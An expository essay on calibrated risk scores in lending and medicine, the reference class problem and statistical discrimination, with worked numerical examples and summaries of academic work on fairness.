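# Calibrated risk predictions and the low-risk person in a high-risk group

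## A default rate and the borrower who would have repaid

A risk model estimates how likely each person in a population is to have some outcome, such as defaulting on a loan or falling ill. Banks, hospitals and courts act on these estimates. The share of people who default can match the predicted share even though many of the people with high estimates would have repaid. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Statisticians, economists, philosophers and lawyers have all written about the separate question of whether it wrongs those people.

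Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) gives a simple example in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe. Suppose 80% of the people in one postal code pay their bills late. A company that refuses loans to everyone there also refuses the 20% who pay on time, for whom the prediction is wrong even though the statistic is correct.

A later article, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022), describes a hypothetical electricity company that looks at customers who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postal code and were born between 1981 and 1987. The company finds that 5% of them disappear owing it money, €1,000 on average. It then starts asking everyone in the group for a €1,000 deposit, and other customers for €100. Alice is asked for the larger deposit because she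 belongs to the group, although she has never missed a payment. The example assumes that the company's records predict future payments correctly in aggregate, so bad data cannot explain why she is asked for more.

In Alice's group, a 5% chance of losing €1,000 means an expected loss of €50 per customer, and 95 customers in 100 will pay everything they owe. The group counts as high-risk only by comparison with other customers, unlike the postal code in the loan example, where most residents really were late payers.

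Deposits like Alice's exist. According to DutchNews.nl's *Privacy watchdog hands €2.7 m fine to credit score firm Experian* (2025), people in the Netherlands complained about having to pay a big deposit to switch energy provider, and the Dutch privacy regulator attributed this to Experian's credit scores. The fine was for collecting and selling personal data illegally, so it doesn't show how accurate the scores were or how many of those customers would have paid their bills.

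### Scores, calibration and thresholds

A risk score is a number between 0 and 1 that a model gives a person as the probability of an outcome. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, compares the ideal risk score to a lookup table that lists, for each combination of recorded facts, how often the outcome occurs among people who share those facts. Recording more facts about a person can therefore change their score. If the only recorded fact is a postal code, the score is the postal code's base rate, the share of people there who have the outcome.

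A score is calibrated if, of all the people with a score r, a share r turn out to have the outcome. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) uses the example of a reported 20% risk: about one in five such cases should have the event. In the notation of *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), where Y is the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for a repayment) and Z is the score, the condition is

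E[Y | Z = z] = z for all z.

In words, the average outcome among people with score z is z itself.

A score can meet this condition over a whole population and miss it badly for groups within it. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026), a paper on medical prediction, constructs a case with 50 men and 50 women and only two possible scores. The 50 people with a score of 0.8 are ten men, whose true rate is 40%, and forty women, whose true rate is 90%. That makes 4 plus 36 events among 50 people, or 80%, which matches the score. The 50 people with a score of 0.2 are forty men with a true rate of 10% and ten women with a true rate of 60%, which makes 4 plus 6 events, or 20%. Yet the score is twice the true rate for every man and too low for every woman. One can rule this out by requiring the score to be calibrated within groups, which means that the same condition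 holds separately inside each group on a stated list.

On real loans the check is a matter of lining up predictions with what borrowers did. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, had access to the full set of applicant data that an American online lending platform feeds into its risk model, though not to the model's own scores. They trained a substitute model on the same data, leaving out race and gender as the law requires, and compared its predicted default rates with the observed ones. The two agreed well for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers. For Black borrowers the model predicted too few defaults, and for women slightly too many. (The platform had to infer race and gender, partly from names, since lenders may not record them.)

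"Calibrated" has another meaning in this literature. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls a score calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to. The score need not equal that rate. The paper points out that a score equal to one minus the true risk meets this definition, although it ranks everyone in reverse order of risk. That score would not meet the condition above.

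Calibration is also always specific to a particular outcome. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* cites a health-care score that was roughly calibrated for patients' costs across racial groups. Black patients incurred lower costs at the same level of illness, so the score understated how much care they needed. The postal-code example has a smaller mismatch of this kind, because the statistic is about paying bills late and the company's decision is about loans. Some late payers would presumably have repaid a loan eventually.

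A lender turns risk scores into decisions by picking a threshold and refusing applicants who score above it. A "positive" is a prediction of default, so a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is an approved applicant who defaults. The false positive rate is the share of refusals among applicants who would have repaid.

### A district with 1,000 applicants

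In an invented district, 1,000 people apply for loans of equal size, and 200 of them would default if they got one, so the base rate is 20%. The lender can also see each applicant's income and credit history. Given this information, 600 applicants have a 5% risk of default, and 30 of them would default. The other 400 have a 42.5% risk, and 170 of them would default.

A borrower who repays earns the lender 0.10 of the loan's value, and a borrower who defaults costs it 0.90. At a default risk of r, the lender's expected gain on a loan is therefore

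0.10 × (1 − r) − 0.90 × r = 0.10 − r.

This is above zero only while r is below 0.10, so the lender approves applicants with a risk below 10% and refuses the rest.

Corbett-Davies and Goel derive a general threshold for a decision-maker who is neutral about risk and faces the same costs with every applicant. It is the benefit of approving a good borrower plus the cost of refusing one, divided by the sum of all four costs and benefits (the other two are the benefit of refusing a defaulter and the cost of approving one). With the district's figures, this is 0.10 divided by 1.00. Two of the four terms are zero here because the lender neither gains nor loses when it refuses somebody. The applicant may lose a good deal, and the threshold would be higher if the lender counted that loss.

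The lender can now choose between two scores. A group-average score gives every member of a group the group's base rate. A finer score uses the fuller information, so it distinguishes between people in the same district.

| | Group-average score | Finer score |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 20% for all 1,000 | 5% for 600, 42.5% for 400 |
| Defaults at each score | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 30 of 600 (5%), 170 of 400 (42.5%) |
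| Calibrated? | Yes | Yes |
| Approved | 0 | 600 |
| Approved, repay | 0 | 570 |
| Approved, default | 0 | 30 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 800 | 230 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 200 | 170 |
| False positive rate | 100% | 28.75% |
| Lender's gain, in loan values | 0 | 57 − 27 = 30 |

Both scores are perfectly calibrated. The group-average score is calibrated almost by definition, because a group's average is the rate at which its members default. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that a predictor can give every member of a group the group's mean probability, be "perfectly calibrated" over the group, and still hurt its qualified members. Requiring calibration within groups does not help if the groups are the districts themselves, because a lender with fifty districts could score every borrower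 at their district's base rate and meet the requirement in all fifty.

Corbett-Davies and Goel show how a bank could exploit this. Suppose that Black and white applicants from the same zip code default at similar rates, and that Black applicants mostly live in zip codes where the rate is high. A bank that scores people by zip code alone, ignoring its other information, will have calibrated scores, and can use them to refuse nearly all its Black applicants. The example closely resembles redlining, the historical practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) adds that no one can tell from the scores and outcomes alone whether a bank has done this. An auditor who sees only that 20% of the people with a 20% score defaulted can't know that 600 of the applicants had a 5% risk. To find that out, the auditor would have to ask what other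 information the bank had about them.

Like the bank in the zip-code example, the lender in the district gives up profit by using the group-average score. It makes no loans and earns nothing, whereas the finer score would bring a net gain equal to the value of 30 loans. On these figures, the lender has no financial reason to prefer the cruder score unless collecting the extra information costs more than that gain.

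The district's invented figures probably overstate how well a lender can predict default. A common measure of how well a score separates defaulters from people who repay is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who repays, counting a tie as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The district's finer score has an AUC of about 0.78, while Coots and colleagues reached 0.665 with all the applicant data of a real lender. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the lower one comes from loans that the platform had already approved, and borrowers are harder to tell apart once the obvious risks are gone.

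The example also overstates what a lender can know. In a real district, nobody could fill in the rows for refused applicants, because someone who is refused a loan has no chance to repay it. The 800 and the 230 are assumptions of the example.

### Low risk on fuller information, or certain to repay

Replacing the group-average score with the finer one reduces the number of false positives from 800 to 230. Saying that the finer score rescued 570 low-risk people and left 230 low-risk people behind would use "low-risk" in two senses.

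The 570 would repay, and their risk comes out low once the lender uses more facts about them. The 230 would also repay, but no fact available to the lender distinguishes them from the 170 who will default, so 42.5% is the right estimate of default risk for all 400. One could call any of the 230 a low-risk borrower only after the outcome is known.

Of the 600 people who are low risk on fuller information, 30 will still default. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that refuses creditworthy applicants, and explain in a footnote that they mean people who would have got a loan if the bank had used all the information it had. By that definition the 30 are creditworthy and the 230 are not, which sounds odd at first but seems right for a judgement that someone has to make in advance.

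Hébert-Johnson and colleagues draw the same distinction from the viewpoint of an auditor who finds, after the event, a set of people who did better than their scores predicted. Either the learning algorithm was "lazy" and missed something in the data, or these people were "simply lucky". The paper's example is a weather forecast, made a year ahead, for ten winter days in two cities. The forecast is an 80% chance of rain each day in city A and 20% in city B, and it then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that the city's sunny days were just as sunny as B's but had a much gloomier forecast. But nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that one can demand accuracy only for groups that were identifiable from the data at the time. Their own standard, multicalibration, requires calibration on every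 group in a large collection of such groups.

The 230 correspond to the sunny days in city A, but the division between them and the 570 may not be fixed by nature.

 It depends on which facts count as available.

Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, separate epistemic errors, which more data or a better model could remove, from aleatoric errors, which come from uncertainty in the outcome itself. They argue that fairness between groups should concern only epistemic errors. To find these, they train several models of about equal accuracy and look for people on whom the models disagree. In their illustration, two classifiers are each right 80% of the time but give different answers for 29% of the cases. They attribute errors that all the models make to chance, provided the models are flexible enough.

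All the models in this procedure use the same recorded facts. Suppose the lender in the district records only the postal code. Every sensible model will then give all 1,000 applicants the same prediction, the models' predictions will never differ, and all 800 false positives will look like bad luck. Someone has to add income and credit history to discover that 570 of them were avoidable. Likewise, a new fact about the remaining 400 might show that some of the 230 were low-risk all along. "Available" can also mean already in the lender's files, obtainable at a price, or obtainable only by the sort of data collection for which the Dutch regulator fined Experian.

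Alice is an ambiguous case because Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe her both as someone who has never missed a payment and as one of the 95% who never will. The electricity company could ask for her payment record, and if such records predict future payments, she is low risk on fuller information. But no one can know yet that she will keep paying. The example mentions nothing that distinguishes the punctual residents of the postal code except their punctuality, so it leaves open whether the company could have identified them.

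Complaints on behalf of the 570 and the 230 may therefore need different arguments. The 570 can complain that the lender overlooked facts relevant to whether they would repay, and that it would have earned more by using them. The 30 who will default can say the same on the day they apply, since nothing yet distinguishes them from the 570. This argument doesn't help the 230, because the lender has already used every fact there is. It can approve them only by approving the 170 as well, which would earn 23 loan values and lose 153. Someone who thinks the 230 have a complaint has to explain why a lender should bear that loss, or why it is wrong to refuse a person on a probability at all, even the best one anybody could have had.

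## What a calibrated score says about one person

A lender who refuses 400 applicants at a default risk of 42.5% can say that the figure was right, since 170 of them would have defaulted. That is a fact about the 400 together. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that getting such totals right is the purpose of having probabilities in the first place, and defines calibration accordingly. Take any set of events with predictions p₁ to p_d, and let each y be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The predictions are calibrated on the set if

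p₁ + … + p_d = y₁ + … + y_d.

The previous section's definition is the special case where all the predictions in the set are equal. Someone with calibrated predictions knows how many events will occur, but not which ones.

Höltgen derives a result about gains from this. Suppose that each event brings the decision-maker a payoff of u(1) if it occurs and u(0) if it doesn't. If the predictions are calibrated on every set of events with the same payoff, then

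Σ [y·u(1) + (1 − y)·u(0)] = Σ [p·u(1) + (1 − p)·u(0)].

The left side is the total the decision-maker will actually receive, and the right side is the expected total, which anyone can calculate beforehand. To prove the equation, we group the events by payoff. Among events with the same payoff, the total depends only on how many occur, and calibrated predictions give that number.

This suits a lender well. With the district's finer score, it can predict 30 defaults among the 600 people it approves, and so a net gain of 30 loan values, without knowing which 30 will default. The cruder group-average score is also calibrated. The lender can use it to work out, correctly, that lending to all 1,000 applicants would lose 100 loan values, but not to choose between them.

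But the condition about equal payoffs matters. Suppose that 100 of the 600 approved applicants want loans ten times as large as everyone else's. At a 5% risk of default, the lender expects five defaults on large loans and 25 on small ones, for a net gain equal to the value of 75 small loans. If 15 large borrowers and 15 small ones default instead, the score is still calibrated over the 600, but the lender loses the value of 15 small loans. The lender needed a score calibrated for each loan size.

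No one can guarantee that predictions will be calibrated, but the lender can check them against past loans. Höltgen gives a bound on how often such a check can mislead. If a method's predictions are too high by 20 percentage points on average over a whole population, at most about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 cases would show an average error below five points. For samples of 500, the bound is 0.4%. A good record is therefore evidence that future predictions will be well calibrated, as long as the new applicants resemble the old ones.

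Unlike the lender, an applicant is concerned with only one loan, and a single prediction can equal the number of defaults only if it is 0 or 1. Höltgen accepts that people who face a few grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, can't count on calibration over so small a set. It may be sensible for them to be more averse to risk than someone who makes many similar decisions. The score is still of some use to them, because if a method has done well in the past, a higher prediction is a stronger reason to expect the event, even in a single case. But the lender's accurate forecast of 170 defaults doesn't benefit any of the 230 refused applicants who would have repaid.

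### The case for calibration within groups

Calibration within groups seems to offer the individual more. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, say it requires that scores "mean what they claim to mean" in each group separately. In the medical example above, a score of 0.8 corresponded to a true rate of 40% among men and 90% among women. A doctor who noticed this would have good reason to take a man's 0.8 less seriously than a woman's. If the score is calibrated for both sexes, the doctor no longer has that reason to treat patients with the same score differently.

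Several philosophers and legal scholars have made this into an argument about fairness. Hu (2024) quotes many of them in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. Deborah Hellman asks what someone who has seen a score should believe about the person who received it. Robert Long asks the same question in terms of rational credence, the degree of confidence that the evidence supports. Brian Hedden answers that a score should have the same evidential value whatever the person's group. If it doesn't, he thinks, using the score seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

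Calibration also has rivals, and it is hard to keep them all. Kleinberg and colleagues consider two further requirements: that people who will default have the same average score in every group, and that people who will repay do too. They prove that no score can meet these two requirements along with calibration within groups, unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason is fairly short. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average score of its defaulters and w the average score of those who repay. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so

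b = b·x + (1 − b)·w, or b·(1 − x + w) = w.

If x and w are the same in two groups, this equation implies that the groups have the same base rate b, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and w = 0). So if one group has a higher default rate, a calibrated but imperfect score can't give both its defaulters and its repayers the same average scores as those in the other group. Many writers who had to choose have kept calibration, partly because the other measures depend on how risk is spread within a group.

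### Emily's score of 8

Hu argues that calibration within groups can't give these writers the assurance they want, because everybody belongs to many groups. In her example, an algorithm gives some people a score of 8, meaning an 80% probability of the outcome. These people differ in race, age and sex, and the eight combinations are equally common. The table shows how many people in each combination have the outcome.

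| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Each row averages 80%, so at this score the algorithm is calibrated for each race, each age group and each combination of the two. It isn't calibrated by sex, since the men average 92.5% and the women 67.5%.

Emily is a white, 20-year-old woman. She has an 80% chance of the outcome as a white person, and also as a 20-year-old. As a woman she has a 67.5% chance, as a white woman 65%, and as a white woman of 20, 70%, so adding a fact can move the figure in either direction. An official who knew only that the algorithm was calibrated by race might conclude that Emily's score of 8 meant the same as anybody else's. That would follow only if race were the right group to use for everyone with a score, in which case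 nothing else about anyone, including sex or disability, could be relevant to the outcome. Hu thinks this problem has escaped notice because the invented people in this literature usually have only one characteristic, such as being black or white or being in one of two rooms, so the question of which group to use never comes up.

Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated on every group. Hu points out that if a predictor makes mistakes, the people it is wrong about form a group on which its scores are miscalibrated. In the district, the 30 approved applicants who would default all have a score of 5%, but their default rate is 100%. A defender of calibration could exclude such groups, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues do, because nobody can identify them beforehand. This reply doesn't address Emily's case, because anyone could have known her sex.

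Hu also argues that finding the right group for each person would not save the argument. Calibration was supposed to reassure an official who doesn't know how to interpret a score. An official with a general method for finding the right group could look up that group's rate and would not need reassurance. This objection may overlook that the people who build a score are rarely the people who read it, so a judge could rely on a method that only the builders had mastered. But the judge would then be relying on the builders' choice of group, and calibration by race would not be evidence that they had chosen well.

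A defender can also give up the claim about individuals and say only that the scores of women as a group mean the same as the scores of men as a group. Hu replies that there are no "woman scores", only the scores of particular women, and that a guarantee about their average is "cold comfort" to any one of them. She discusses an example from Benjamin Eva that shows why. An insurer gives every driver with good credit a risk score of 5% and every driver with bad credit 10%. The true risk of young drivers is 3.75% whatever their credit. For old drivers it is 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad. The two age groups have the same average risk and the same average score, and Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair to both. Yet an old driver with good credit gets the same score as a young driver whose risk is 50% higher, and the justification is that old drivers with bad credit get the same score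 as less risky young drivers.

Hedden takes an intermediate position, that scores miscalibrated by group are unfair to individuals because of their group membership. Hu objects that we can't tell from a statistic why a particular score is wrong. An algorithm that combines dozens of facts about Emily doesn't first classify her as a woman and then score her as one. Her score may be too high because of her sex, her age, or something nobody has thought to tabulate.

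These objections don't make calibration within groups worthless, and Hu says it may have some other justification. Miscalibration on a visible group is a good reason to distrust a score. An official who finds that women with a score of 8 have the outcome only 67.5% of the time has learned that the score leaves out something relevant, and can correct for it. But a score that is calibrated for both races may still leave out something relevant, so calibration for a few groups is weak evidence about any one person in them.

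### The reference class problem

The question of which figure is Emily's own goes back to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named it the problem of the reference class. A reference class is the set of people whose outcome rate is used as the probability for one of them. A person belongs to many such sets with different rates, so someone has to choose which one to use.

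Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Insurers do roughly this, but statistics tend to become less reliable as classes get narrower. If the default risk is 20%, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 0.8 of a percentage point in a class of 2,500 people and by about eight points in a class of 25. The proposal doesn't settle how much reliability to give up for a closer match. It also fails when two classes overlap and neither is narrower. For example, a lender might have figures for nurses and for people under 30, but none for nurses under 30. Reichenbach's advice was to collect the missing figures, but a lender who must decide today can't wait for them.

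Another proposal, from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, is to use one's total evidence about the person. But nobody else shares every fact about a given applicant, so the matching class contains only her, and there is no rate to count. The evidence would have to be turned into a number some other way. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, shows how hard this is even with plenty of data. Suppose Karl is about to take a statistics exam. He has failed 10% of his other exams, and 40% of the other students have failed this one. Each figure is a sensible estimate of his risk for someone who knows only that figure. Someone who knows both should use both, along with everyone's results in all the other exams, since these show how able Karl is and how hard the exam is. These results can in principle be combined, but the method requires advanced mathematics and is hard to apply.

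Philosophers used to see the reference class problem as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability as the rate at which something occurs in a series of cases. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations have versions of it too. The classical interpretation divides the number of favourable cases by the number of equally possible ones. Dawid notes that two tossed coins give three cases if one counts heads (none, one or two) and four if one also records how each coin landed. The theory gives no reason to prefer either list. Subjectivists, who define probability as a degree of belief, still have to decide which facts should guide the belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes this objection to a proposal that doctors should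 avoid the problem by treating probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients.

Hájek, whom Hu quotes, thinks the prospects for a theory of the right reference class are "dim", whether it appeals to the narrowest class or to total evidence. Höltgen thinks there is no problem to solve. On this view, every probability comes from a prediction method, which combines a way of describing cases with a model that turns descriptions into numbers. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets of events, so people should choose one they expect to be calibrated on the sets they care about. Even fixing the reference class would not fix the probability, since two mortality tables may give different chances that a consumptive Englishman aged 50 (Hájek's example) will live to 61.

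The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the problem troubles someone who expects each person to have one correct probability, and Höltgen has dropped that expectation. This is a good answer for a lender, which can name the sets it cares about, such as all the loans it makes this year. It is less satisfactory for the applicant, because the lender chooses the method with its own sets in mind. Höltgen suggests justifying policies rather than single decisions, so the lender could defend its method as a sound policy for all applicants together. But the lender must then defend its choice of reference class to the people it affects, and calibration alone can't justify that choice, because the group-average score is calibrated too.

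### Whether a person has a true risk

The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces the figure to the Myriad Genetics website, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in one of two genes. He asks whether she was right to treat it as her own risk. Höltgen answers that she was, as long as we remember that the figure depends on classing her as a carrier and on data about other carriers.

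Dawid looks for a truer figure behind this one using the example of Sam, who wants to know his risk of dying in the next 12 months. We can start with the death rate among people of Sam's age and sex, then keep only those who match him in smoking, diet and exercise, and go on adding facts. The rate might settle at some value, which would be Sam's "deep" risk, but there is little evidence that it does. Such evidence would be hard to collect, since the number of matching people shrinks until only Sam is left. With enough detail about a coin, the thumb that tosses it and the surrounding air, we might be able to predict how it will land, and its deep probability of heads would be 0 or 1. By that standard, each of the 230 refused applicants who would have repaid has a risk of 0 and each of the other 170 a risk of 1, so being low-risk would simply mean that one is going to repay. Dawid doubts that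 anyone has such detailed information in mind, but he can't say where to stop adding facts either.

*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015), which Dawid wrote with Peter Imrey, treats a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks. It also points out that one person's outcome can't fully determine that person's risk, since people with the same risk can have different outcomes. A group default rate of 20% fits a group in which everyone has a 20% risk equally as well as a group in which a fifth of the members are certain to default and the rest are certain to repay.

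Dawid then works in the opposite direction, starting with forecasts for individual cases and asking what outcomes could show about them. Suppose it rains only on odd-numbered days, and a forecaster announces a 50% chance every day. The forecasts are right on average, and right for the days given a 50% chance, which is all of them. But someone who checks only the odd-numbered days will find that it rained on every one. The strictest test lets a checker pick any set of days using only the information the forecaster had. Dawid reports a proof that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test over an endless series of cases, their forecasts must get closer and closer together.

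This is the closest Dawid comes to a correct individual risk, and it has serious limits. Changing the forecasts for any finite number of people wouldn't affect the result, so it can't determine the risk for any one of them. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass the test. The result also depends on the information used. Forecasters with more facts will reach different figures, which average out to the cruder ones, much as the district's 5% and 42.5% average out to 20%. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist, though he thinks people can still make useful probability judgements about individuals. Asked about Cain, a prisoner up for parole, he would give the odds at which he would bet on a violent act and invite others to check his record on similar cases. He would want to use the most detailed information available, but more detail makes forecasts harder to get right,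 so a court might prefer a few simple characteristics.

If Dawid is right, a refused borrower can't complain that the lender got her true risk wrong, and the lender can't defend itself by saying that 42.5% is her true risk. They can still argue about whether the lender had, or could have obtained, facts that would have given her a different score. Dawid holds that someone with access to more detailed information should use it rather than a cruder average. This supports the complaint of the 600 applicants who are refused only when the lender uses the group-average score.

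### Two accurate models that disagree

Two lenders with the same facts may still give a borrower different scores. One model might put her risk at 5% and another at 20%, even though both are equally accurate over all applicants. If both lenders set their threshold at 10%, only the first would approve her. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show that such disagreements can't be both widespread and impossible to resolve if both sides accept the same data. They measure a model's error by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0).

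In an invented example of their procedure, two models agree about 800 of 1,000 applicants. For another 100 people, the first model predicts a 30% risk and the second 10%. For the last 100, the first predicts 10% and the second 30%. In each of these groups of 100, 20 people default. The models are equally accurate because both miss the default rate by ten percentage points in each group.

The two sides first agree on how large a gap between predictions counts as a disagreement, say five points, and what share of people can remain in dispute, say 5%. They divide the people in dispute into two groups, according to which model gives the higher score. In each group they compare the models' average predictions with the actual default rate. The two averages differ by more than five points, so at least one model must be off by at least two and a half. They take the model and group with the largest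 error, weighted by the number of people affected, and shift that model's predictions for that group by the size of the error. They then repeat the process with the adjusted predictions.

Each shift lowers the model's Brier score by the share of people affected times the square of the error, here 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. (The full procedure rounds the shifts slightly.) A Brier score can't fall below zero, so the process must end, and it ends only when fewer than 5% of people are still in dispute. In the example, this takes four shifts, after which both models give all 200 people a risk of 20%. Analysts often find equally accurate models that disagree. Roth and colleagues attribute this to the habit of searching within one type of model, such as decision trees of limited depth. The corrected model may not belong to that type.

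The procedure guarantees that the two models will agree, but not that their predictions are true. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose half the days at random, before the start of time, to be certainly wet and the rest certainly dry. Nobody could tell the two apart from a record of dates and rainfall. In the loan example, some of the 200 may have a risk much lower than 20% because of facts that neither model used. Roth and colleagues say that if a model leaves out something crucial about a person, one should add it, and their guarantee holds however detailed the description becomes. But someone has to suspect that the fact matters and then collect it.

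The guarantee may also need a great deal of data. The sufficient sample size grows in proportion to 1/(α³ε²), where α is the share of people about whom the models still disagree and ε is the gap that counts as disagreement. Roth and colleagues call this remarkably little, because it doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. But for models to agree within one percentage point about 99% of people, the formula gives some ten billion records, and constant factors make the number larger. This is a worst-case figure, and real models may need far fewer, as the four shifts above suggest. Still, few lenders could rely on the guarantee at that precision.

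Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, separate the problem of estimating one person's probability from the problem of making many predictions at once. They argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the second problem but can't solve the first. The earlier paper has a character, Kasey, who belongs to the 1% still in dispute and is not consoled by agreement about everybody else. Roth and colleagues admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. But because there are few people like him, a decision-maker can afford to send their cases to a panel of experts, or to give them the benefit of the doubt by using the more favourable score. With 1,000 applicants this would concern about ten people, and even if the lender approved all ten and every one defaulted, it would lose nine loan values. (The promise that such people are rare depends on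 a sample that represents the population.)

This would not help the 230, since two models built on the lender's facts should agree about them. Roth and colleagues propose another way to object to a score. Anyone may challenge a model by naming a group for which its average prediction is wrong, and the model's owner must correct it unless the group is too small or the error too slight. A refused borrower would have to find a large group of people like her and show that they repay more often than predicted, which will be difficult if the lender has refused them too.

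## How the group average enters one person's score

A lender who tests every applicant still has a reason to consider the applicant's group, because tests are imperfect. A very good result may be partly luck, and luck is the more likely explanation if few members of the group are really that good. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) used this idea to explain how employers who aren't prejudiced against Black or female workers might still discriminate against them.

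Phelps compares the employer to a traveller in a strange town who can have dinner at the hotel or somewhere else. A traveller who always eats out, without enquiring first, discriminates against the hotel and will sometimes miss the better meal. The rule is still rational if the traveller believes the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time and finding out more would take too much time or money. Likewise, an employer might use skin colour or sex as a stand-in for facts it hasn't collected, if it believes that Black or female applicants are less qualified on average.

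Economists call the use of a group's average as evidence about a member, when information about that member is incomplete, statistical discrimination. Gary Becker's older theory explains discrimination by prejudice, with some employers disliking having Black employees and giving up profit to avoid it. The two kinds of employer may turn away the same people, but perfect information about each applicant would change only the statistical discriminator's decisions. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, reports a standard objection to Becker, that unprejudiced employers should make more money and eventually take over the market. Employers who rely on accurate averages don't give up profit in this way. Phelps did not claim to know how much discrimination is statistical, and added that it is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical".

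### The estimate

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restate the theory in a few lines. Let q be an applicant's true quality, which for a lender might be the ability to repay. (High numbers are good here, unlike with risk scores.) The lender can't observe q, only a signal

y = q + u,

where u is a random error that averages zero and has nothing to do with q. Within the applicant's group, quality follows a normal distribution with mean a. The best estimate of q is then

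(1 − w) × a + w × y, where w = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u)).

The weight w is the signal's reliability, the share of the variation in signals that comes from real differences in quality. If an applicant's signal is ten points above the group mean and w is 0.6, we should expect six of those points to be real and four to be noise. At w = 0 the signal is all noise and everybody gets the group mean, as with the district's group-average score. At w = 1 the group mean has no effect.

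Suppose w is 0.6, one group has a mean of 60, and another has a mean of 40. An applicant with a signal of 70 gets an estimate of 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 66 in the 60 group, and 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 70 = 58 in the 40 group. If the lender approves everyone with an estimate above 62, applicants need a signal above about 63 in the 60 group and about 77 in the 40 group.

### Two ways of averaging the errors

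To check its estimates, the lender can take everyone with an estimate of 66 and find out how good they really were. Some will turn out better than 66 and some worse, but in both groups the average will be 66. The estimates are therefore calibrated within groups, in the sense used for quantities rather than probabilities.

An applicant with a true quality of 70 may prefer to average over the people who are as good as she is. Their signals average 70, because the random errors cancel here too. Their estimates average

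(1 − w) × a + w × q,

which falls short of q by (1 − w)(q − a). In the 60 group the average estimate is 66, a shortfall of 4. In the 40 group it is 58, a shortfall of 12. People below their group's mean gain from the same formula: someone in the 40 group with a quality of 30 gets 34 on average. Over the whole group, the gains and losses add up to zero.

Both averages are correct, and they differ because they cover different people. Among members of the 40 group with an estimate of 58, some have a quality of 70 and more have a quality of 50. The lender can't tell them apart, so it gives them all the same estimate, which is right for them on average. Better applicants in a weak group therefore get estimates that are, on average, below their true quality, and the gap is larger for the best applicants.

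If the cut-off is 62 and two applicants of quality 70 both get a signal of exactly 70, the lender approves the one from the 60 group, whose estimate is 66, and refuses the one from the 40 group, whose estimate is 58. Because the signal is noisy, an applicant from the 40 group can still be approved if their signal is high enough. If quality has a standard deviation of 20 in each group, an applicant of quality 70 has a 66% chance of approval in the 60 group and a 34% chance in the 40 group. With a more accurate test (w = 0.9), the average estimates rise to 69 and 67, and the chances of approval rise to 88% and 80%. How close real credit data come to that accuracy is an empirical question.

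Equally qualified people from groups with the same mean can also get different estimates if the signal is less reliable for one group. Suppose both means are 50, but w is 0.8 in one group and 0.4 in the other. An applicant of quality 70 then gets an average estimate of 66 in the first group and 58 in the second, as before. Aigner and Cain consider such a difference in reliability plausible, and cite evidence that the SAT, an American college admissions test, predicted Black students' grades less reliably than white students'. If pay equalled the estimate, the two groups would earn the same on average, because below-average members of the less reliably tested group would gain as much as above-average members lost.

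But a cut-off upsets this balance, since a weak applicant who is overestimated and still falls below it gains nothing. In Aigner and Cain's extreme case, a test measures ability perfectly for white applicants and not at all for Black ones, and the cut-off is at the mean. The employer hires half the white applicants and no Black ones, although the groups are equally able. In *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, Fang and Moro (2010) describe a related result for competitions, in which the probability that every job goes to the group with the more informative signals approaches one as the number of candidates for each job grows.

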